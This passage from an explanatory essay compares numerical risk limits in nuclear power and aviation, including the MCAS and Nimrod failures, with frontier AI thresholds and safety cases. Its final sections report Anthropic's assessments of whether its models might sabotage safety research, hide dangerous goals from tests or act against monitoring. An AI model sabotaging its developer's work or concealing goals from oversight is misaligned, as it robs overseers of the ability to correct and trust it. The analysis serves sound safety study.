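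Estimates for the scenarios that analysts do include can also be far off. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the estimated difference fell to a factor of two. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors worked much less reliably than risk assessments had predicted.

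The world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, with three severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) that damaged five reactor cores. That is one damaged core in about 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the rate the NRC's limit allows. But the three cores at Fukushima failed together, so it is fairer to count accidents:

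| Assumed rate | Accidents expected in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's limit) | 1.45 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the estimate in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study) | 0.73 | 4% |

The record is therefore consistent with reactors that just met the limit on average, but hard to reconcile with the 1975 estimate. Counting partial meltdowns, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the record look worse.

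The industry usually replies that this average is a poor guide to the risk of a modern plant. The reactor at Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and the 1975 study covered only American reactors. The containment at Three Mile Island held, and operators have strengthened their plants after each accident. These are good reasons not to apply the historical rate to a particular reactor today, but they are a weaker defence of the calculations, because a risk assessment is supposed to account for poor sea defences and operators' mistakes.

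Because the goals are expressed in deaths, they also leave out some kinds of harm, and an accident that ruins a region can count for little against them. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed nobody promptly. In 2000, NRC staff pointed out that a goal for land contamination would show the importance of the issue, but recommended against one because the consequences were too hard to predict. After Fukushima, the commission again decided not to develop such a goal.

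The NRC has never treated meeting the goals as sufficient; plants must also comply with its detailed engineering rules. In 1990 it decided that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the goals to help judge whether its rules are strict enough as a whole, and whether an upgrade would improve safety enough to justify making existing plants pay for it.

### The British bands

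British regulators use two limits with a wide band between them. They first published the scheme for nuclear power and later applied the approach to other industries, though not always with the same figures. For a member of the public living near a nuclear plant, the bands are:

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk, whatever the cost |
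| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more than keeping it there |

These figures look like EPA's for toxic air pollutants, but EPA's apply to a lifetime, so Britain's upper limit allows about 70 times as much risk each year. Most of the protection in Britain therefore has to come from ALARP.

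The idea comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road gave way. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides secure. It held that an employer must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and may refuse to take them only if there is a "gross disproportion", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says courts have given little guidance since then.

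In practice, engineers often express the rule as

a measure is required if its cost ≤ D × the value of the harm it prevents

where D, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1. Imagine a measure that would halve a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 for 400 people over 40 years. It would prevent 0.4 deaths on average. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending £800,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator would have to spend up to £2.4 million. (All these figures are invented.)

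ALARP requires an operator to keep working on safety after it has met the upper limit. It also brings back some comparison with peers, because inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation consult "relevant good practice", which can include what other companies and countries do. A plant can be well within the numerical limit and still fall short of ALARP because others have shown that a better precaution is practicable.

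Critics say that ALARP is vague and makes regulators too cautious, and Britain and the United States are now reconsidering such rules. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November 2025, recommended that the British government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects a recommendation on gross disproportion to matter well beyond nuclear power. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by September 2026 (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). In the United States, the NRC has proposed dropping a similar rule that requires companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". A radiation specialist quoted in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old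 radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) calls it "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds without stating how much risk they will tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend choosing the tolerable risk first and working out the capability threshold from it. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to judge its engineering rules.

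Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Analysts estimate that five groups a year would seek the model's help, and that its safeguards would stop 90 percent of them, so on average half a group a year gets through. The model's help may then raise a group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 5,000:

5 × 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 1/10,000

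If the safeguards stopped 99.9 percent, the permitted increase would be 1 in 50. The developer could set its capability threshold where tests suggest the help exceeds the first figure, and require the stronger safeguards above that threshold.

Koessler and colleagues argue that limits in the same unit let a developer treat biological and cyber risks consistently, and that setting them in advance makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after the fact. But they want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them, because current estimates are so unreliable. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different people assess each stage of making a weapon, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate.

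*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and European rules call for developers to define their own criteria.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers have made more progress on estimating risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

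In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used a similar model to estimate the cost of unrestricted public access to an AI with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. They started from about $500 billion a year in existing cyber harm and estimated that such access would add $67.9 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would give them.

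The researchers chose most of the inputs and describe the result as illustrative. The starting figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they left out AI's help to defenders. But even the lowest starting figure gives about $13.6 billion of added harm, far above the $1 billion limit. If AI defences also cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the simplest attacks, the total would be about $6 billion. A rough model can therefore support a firm conclusion when the result is far from the limit, but not in closer cases, such as whether access for vetted customers is safe enough, where the answer changes with the assumptions.

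For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. Their proposed threshold for cyberattacks applies to any model that can complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, and doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. Testers can check it without first predicting the harm, as with the NRC's limit on core damage.

### How far the nuclear method carries over

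The NRC had almost no experience of severe accidents when it set its goals, so the lack of a failure record separates AI from nuclear power less than it first appears. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a reactor meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, twice what the world had accumulated by 2011. Nuclear engineers instead test pumps, valves and generators separately and combine the results.

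An AI model can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and testing alone can't establish very low failure rates for software. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues add that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related. This is the same error as treating the backup generators as independent. The record of attacks without AI, which researchers need for comparison, will also become less useful as more attackers use AI.

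*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a more modest version that uses broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise probabilities. Bands express what is known more honestly, but one that covers a factor of ten can't show whether a developer is just inside or just outside a limit.

Intelligent adversaries are a harder problem than equipment failures because they can choose the most damaging moment, look for the weakest safeguard, and try again after failing. If an attacker could try to obtain a pathogen in three ways, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 27 percent. A calculation that considered only one route would put the risk at 10 percent.

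The NRC avoided this problem by leaving sabotage out of its goals, because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It instead requires American plants to have defenses against a specified kind of attacking force. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard similarly lists the kinds of thief it should stop. AI developers could also set numerical limits only for accidents and specify which attackers their safeguards must defeat. But deliberate misuse is one of the main risks they need to limit, so a numerical standard that excluded it would be much less complete than one for reactors.

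The nuclear goals also give strange results when applied to a global catastrophe. If an AI had a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone, it would add 5 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death, which exactly meets the NRC's goal for prompt deaths. That level of risk means an average of one death every 200 years among 10,000 people living near a reactor, but 4,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people. With the AI, those deaths would all come at once, almost certainly after a very long time with none.

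A limit for AI therefore has to take the size of the disaster into account. In 1980, the NRC's advisers suggested doing this by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would have counted as about 4,000 separate deaths. The NRC's final goals don't include this weighting.

People would still have to agree on the limit. According to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Even within the nuclear industry, a trade group proposed an individual risk limit in 1981 20 times as high as the NRC's eventual goal for prompt deaths. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI's promoters have avoided this debate by appealing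 to an arms race, which lets them lower safety standards without saying how much risk they accept.

The NRC took seven years to go from its advisers' first recommendation to a final policy. A similar process for AI could start with a provisional limit, as the NRC did in 1983, and revise it after a trial.

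## Failure limits for airliners

The NRC's goals cover only severe reactor accidents. Aviation regulators also limit less serious failures, and they set stricter limits where the possible harm is worse. This graded approach is the closest industrial parallel to AI policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable models.

### The severity ladder

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. It expects manufacturers to list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail, which it calls failure conditions, and to judge how bad each would be. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

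| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

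Each severity category above minor has a limit 100 times stricter than the category below it. The highest category is the loss of one aircraft, so a failure that would kill two people can have the same limit as one that would kill 300.

The figures are approximate because data on component failures are imprecise, so a calculated result up to three times the catastrophic limit can still pass. Even if a design meets the limit, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with rare exceptions. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By this rule, the filters and logging that one setting switched off for Anthropic's contractors would have counted as a single safeguard.

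Engineers usually reach 1 in a billion by combining parts that are much less reliable. Suppose a main component fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing for one hour in every 1,000. The chance of losing both in a given hour is

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

The FAA doesn't ask for a calculation for minor failures. It accepts that today's airliners meet the limit because manufacturers follow common industry practice. The FAA therefore relies on comparison with peers for minor failures, but on an absolute limit for failures that could kill many people.

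### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators developed the figure from their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA describes their reasoning in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so systems should cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours.
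3. An airliner was assumed to have at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and each received an equal share of that risk.

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

The regulators had found with Concorde that analysing every hazard and adding up the results was impractical, so they divided the total equally instead.

The limit began as a comparison with peers, because its starting number was the safety record of existing airliners. If they had crashed ten times as often, the same reasoning would have allowed each catastrophic failure once in 100 million hours. The limit now works as an absolute standard, because it has not changed with the record since then. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5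 to 3 million flights. The FAA still uses the Concorde figures, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

The limit for each failure condition is based on an airliner with 100 such conditions. An airliner with 300, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. An air taxi with 20 catastrophic failure conditions would then have to be five times as safe overall as the airliner in the original calculation.

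Because the limit applies to each flight hour, the expected number of accidents still rises with the amount of flying. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 75 million hours in all. Over that time, a single failure condition at the limit would have about a 7 percent chance of causing a crash, and a hundred such conditions would cause seven or eight crashes on average. An AI limit set per conversation would likewise allow more failures as the number of conversations grew.

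### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can use experience with similar parts to estimate how often a pump or sensor will fail. Software faults are there from the start rather than developing through wear, and each one causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. In principle, testers could run the software on realistic inputs and count the failures, but at a failure rate of 1 in a billion they would wait a very long time for the first one.

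Testing the software for a billion hours on one machine would take about 114,000 years, and even that would not be enough to show that it met the limit. If a program fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

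Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter requirement, a 1 in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

Another shortcut is to track how much more reliable a program becomes as programmers fix it, then project the trend forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

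A third idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among their outputs. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, and nobody can confirm that by experiment at such low failure rates. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty with backup generators, though they at least have records of how generators fail.

As an exception, Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could be enough for software that receives one input a month, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that where a measurement is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss ways to reduce the risk. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability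 for Software-Based Systems* that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually rigorously demonstrate that it is as reliable as required.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run millions of test conversations in parallel. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations would take about 3 million conversations without a failure, which is feasible. But the result would hold only for conversations like those in the test. A developer would learn little about how the model responds to attackers, who look for the unusual inputs that make it fail.

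### Grading the work instead of the result

Since nobody can measure such low failure rates, regulators ask for more careful development where a failure would be worse. The FAA calls this development assurance. For software, it recognises the industry standard DO-178C, which has five levels.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Level | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
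| Catastrophic | A | Each condition in a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | B | Each decision must come out both ways |
| Major | C | Each statement must run at least once |
| Minor | D | No requirement for the code's structure, only tests against written requirements |
| None | E | The standard sets no requirements |

For example, a program might be meant to retract the landing gear if the plane is in the air *and* the pilot has moved the lever, but a programmer writes "or" by mistake. At Level C, one test with both conditions true would be enough, and the program would pass. Level B would add a test in which the gear should stay down, but the faulty program would still pass if the tester made both conditions false. Level A also requires tests with only one condition true, and these would reveal that the gear could retract on the ground.

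The developers of a Level A program have done the work that the standard requires for software that could cause a catastrophe, but they haven't shown that the program fails less than once in a billion hours. Critics have long objected that the most thorough testing is extremely expensive and that its benefits are poorly established. The low rate of airliner crashes is good evidence that the whole system of design, testing and regulation works, but it doesn't show how much this testing contributes.

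Anthropic's ASL-3 standard likewise required practices, such as filters, without stating how often they could fail. Relying on practices is easier to justify in aviation, because programmers there can check their code against written requirements, whereas nobody can write down what a general-purpose model should do in every situation. Aviation regulators have also been able to learn from decades of accidents and near misses which practices were inadequate.

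### How Boeing rated MCAS

Failure limits work only if manufacturers classify the severity of each failure correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer gets this wrong.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading from just one of them could activate MCAS. If the pilots reversed the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

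Boeing rated the consequences of MCAS wrongly moving the stabilizer as major in normal flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined the rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it with their ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

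Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance on which the four seconds were based. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even expected ones.

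Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the fault that might cause it. A faulty sensor would also have made the control column shake violently and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing therefore never tested whether pilots could identify the problem among several alarms. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds as well as high ones. It repeated its simulator evaluation and left the rating unchanged.

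On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the plane's previous flight, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. Its crew also appear to have switched off the motor, but the plane was already pointing so far down that they had to keep pulling on the column. They apparently switched the motor back on shortly before MCAS acted for the last time.

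### What the rating changed

The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The no-single-failure rule also applies only to catastrophic failures. If Boeing had rated the MCAS failure as catastrophic, it could not have let one faulty sensor set off the system.

The lower rating would have been safe only if pilots almost always recovered. Suppose that MCAS went wrong once in 100,000 hours and that pilots failed to recover in a share q of cases. To keep crashes below 1 in a billion hours,

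1/100,000 × q ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

so q could be no more than 1 in 10,000. If pilots failed one time in ten, this fault alone would cause a crash every million hours, as often as severe accidents from all causes in the record that British regulators had started from. On the three flights that the NTSB describes, one crew recovered and two did not.

Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in a less common range of flying conditions, and that rating required a probability below 1 in 10 million. Boeing counted the 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be flying in that range toward meeting this limit, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a safety limit.

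More thorough testing of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The fault was in the design and in the assumptions about pilots. A higher rating would have helped mainly by forcing engineers to reconsider both.

### Who checked the rating

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports a review panel's finding that some of these employees faced "undue pressures". The US Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough.

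The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions were in Boeing's internal documents, and Boeing did not update some of its FAA submissions to show that MCAS could now activate at low speeds. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

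Boeing and the FAA followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a completely new certificate. Those rules required Boeing to reassess the parts it had changed and any parts that the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were in neither group, although MCAS now depended on them. An AI developer could leave the same gap if it connected an existing model to a new tool and tested only the tool.

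### What changed after 346 deaths

The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash. In its review of the redesigned plane, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as safety issues. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about pilots' reaction time was one of those that had failed.

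The FAA's guidance was also old. Boeing assessed MCAS under a 1988 document, although an advisory group had recommended changes in 2001. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated the rule, and new guidance followed within days. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and consider what happens if they don't. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires more aviation companies, including manufacturers, to have a formal system for managing safety.

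The new guidance still relies on judgement. The FAA says that classifying failures is "necessarily qualitative", and considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews will make mistakes. A manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them.

### Ratings for AI models

A severity-based standard depends on classifying each failure correctly. Underrating a failure's severity by one step can make its limit 100 times too loose, and more precise calculations won't correct that. People can make such errors in good faith. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and says he isn't talking about human wickedness.

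Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks serve the same purpose as the severity rating, and it is often unclear from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic handled such uncertainty better than Boeing when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards. Boeing gave MCAS the lower rating based on an assumption it had not properly tested. Giving the highest rating whenever there is doubt would be very expensive, but a regulator could require it where the lower rating depends on people reacting correctly in an emergency.

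AI developers make similar assumptions about their own staff. When OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can only raise an alert, the possible damage depends partly on how fast someone responds. OpenAI could measure response times with unannounced drills in which the real alert arrives among several false ones.

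## Safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft and for Anthropic's models

The FAA saw only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis for MCAS, too late to change the design. In some other industries, a company has to give the regulator a safety case, which is its full argument that a system is safe, together with the evidence, and can't operate until the regulator accepts it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its AI models in the risk reports that its 2026 policy requires, although no regulator has to accept them.

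### How safety cases spread after Piper Alpha

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is that something is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence includes test results, inspections and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into narrower ones that someone can check.

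Britain's nuclear industry already worked this way when Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, caught fire on July 6, 1988. Workers had started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his findings in 1990.

Until then, inspectors had mainly checked platforms against detailed rules. Cullen recommended requiring each operator to show the regulator that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. This moved the burden of proof to the operator. An unconvinced inspector no longer had to find a specific fault, because a platform could not run without an accepted case.

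Other British industries and the armed forces later adopted safety cases. Cullen warned against valuing the document for its own sake. In a later inquiry into a rail crash, he wrote that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft developed from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate.

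*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire.

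Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the main dangers. He concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces this finding in full.

The Nimrod safety case failed mainly because the people who wrote it, and others involved, already believed the aircraft was safe. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork, and their work on it could hardly have led them to a different conclusion. The review called it a "tickbox" exercise in a passage reproduced by Bruxelles2 (2009).

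A long record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed during those 30 years. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 were all important causes of the fire, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. When the safety case was completed, Nimrods with all three flaws had been flying for at most 16 years. Earlier incidents should also have been a warning.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed the faults of military safety cases in a speech to the nuclear industry. They fall into four groups:

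| Where the fault lay | What Haddon-Cave criticised |
|---|---|
| The document | It was too long and obscure, it buried the main points in detail, and it ended up as "shelf-ware" |
| The authors | The ministry routinely outsourced the work to industry and took too little advice from the people who operated the aircraft |
| The analysis | Authors assumed the aircraft was safe, ignored its age, dug through old documents, and put in effort out of proportion to the risk |
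| The checks | People wrote the case only to comply with the rules, and auditors examined only the process |

He called the result "paper safety" and proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". In an earlier speech, published as Judiciary UK's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that budget cuts and reorganisation had also distracted the ministry. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

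### Three kinds of argument about AI

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI developer could use in a safety case. Three of them have become the most common:

- **The model can't do it.** The evidence is mostly from tests of capability.
- **Safeguards prevent it.** The evidence comes from people who try to defeat the safeguards, and from checks that the safeguards are running.
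- **The model would not do it.** The evidence comes from the way the developer trained the model and from how the model behaves in tests and in use.

The first argument is the easiest to support, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough. The developer then has to rely on one of the others.

The UK's AI Security Institute has helped to develop examples of all three. In 2024 its researchers worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a template for arguing that a model can't add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The template starts with the ways an attacker might use the model and uses test tasks that are easier than the real attacks. If the model fails the easier tasks, it is unlikely to manage the real attacks. In 2025 institute staff helped to write a sketch of an argument based on safeguards and another based on training models to behave well. The training argument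 depends on unsolved research problems, which the sketch lists.

Here is a short safety case for an invented Model X, with invented evidence:

- **Main claim:** Customers can't get enough help from Model X to make a known chemical weapon. This follows if both of the claims below are true.
  - **Claim A:** All use of Model X goes through the filters. *Evidence:* a list of every system that runs the model, and daily checks of live traffic.
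  - **Claim B:** Nobody can get past the filters for long enough to make a weapon. *Evidence:* paid experts tried for 1,000 hours and failed.

Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure of Claim A and 90 percent sure of Claim B, and the two are independent. The chance that both are true is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

so there is about a one in seven chance that the argument fails. Paying experts to spend more time on the filters would raise confidence only in Claim B. Even if the developer became certain of that claim, it could be no more than 95 percent sure of both. At Anthropic, Claim A was the one that was false for eleven months, when contractors used its models without the filters.

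### Four ratings in February 2026

Anthropic practised this kind of argument in 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers whether its models might sabotage its work. It presented the exercise as preparation for possible future obligations. The first report under the new policy followed in February 2026. Anthropic rated four risks, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

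| Risk | Rating | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible | The model would not do it, with support from limits on its abilities and from monitoring |
| Automated research | Very low | The model can't do it |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards prevent it |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model can't help enough |

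Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen and gave reasons why each was unlikely.

Anthropic supported its sabotage argument with four claims. Its usual training was unlikely to give a model persistent dangerous goals, and tests of Opus 4.6 had found no sign of any. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and it was not capable enough to carry out ambitious harmful plans under the company's monitoring. Anthropic thought that no single claim was sufficient but that together they made the risk very low.

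The argument about automated research was simpler, but the tests supporting it were becoming less useful as evidence. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. In a second set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Researchers call such tests saturated because they can no longer distinguish a model close to the threshold from one far past it.

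Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, given better supporting software, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none of them thought so. They said the model struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks and to set priorities. But their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

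The results on new weapons were also hard to interpret. On questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Specialists who worked with it for two days found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce original ideas. Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker. This is partly why it gave this risk its least reassuring rating.

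### What "very low" means without a number

Anthropic did not attach probabilities to its overall ratings. It was most worried about sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by roughly half or more, but it didn't say how likely such sabotage was.

Readers can therefore interpret the same words very differently. Suppose a safety case says that a dangerous flaw is "very unlikely" and that safeguards would "probably" stop the harm. One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 50 chance of a flaw and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail. Another might assume 1 in 10,000 and 10 percent:

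1/50 × 1/2 = 1 in 100

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

The earlier examples used a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the first reader would conclude that the risk was a hundred times too high, and the second that it was ten times lower than necessary.

Ratings in words also make it harder to see whether the risk is growing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible" in its 2025 pilot. Anthropic later used the same phrase for the more capable Opus 4.6. The risk may have stayed the same or risen several times over within the same category.

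For each risk, Anthropic assesses both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, the level of risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute measure prevents a company from excusing itself by pointing to careless rivals. But Anthropic doesn't specify how much risk the industry may create, so the measure isn't a complete absolute standard.

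In February, Anthropic gave sabotage and automated research the same rating on both measures. If ten similar developers each created an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Both figures can count as "very low" only if that category covers at least a tenfold range. Readers need to know which end of the range applies to judge whether the industry is within a limit.

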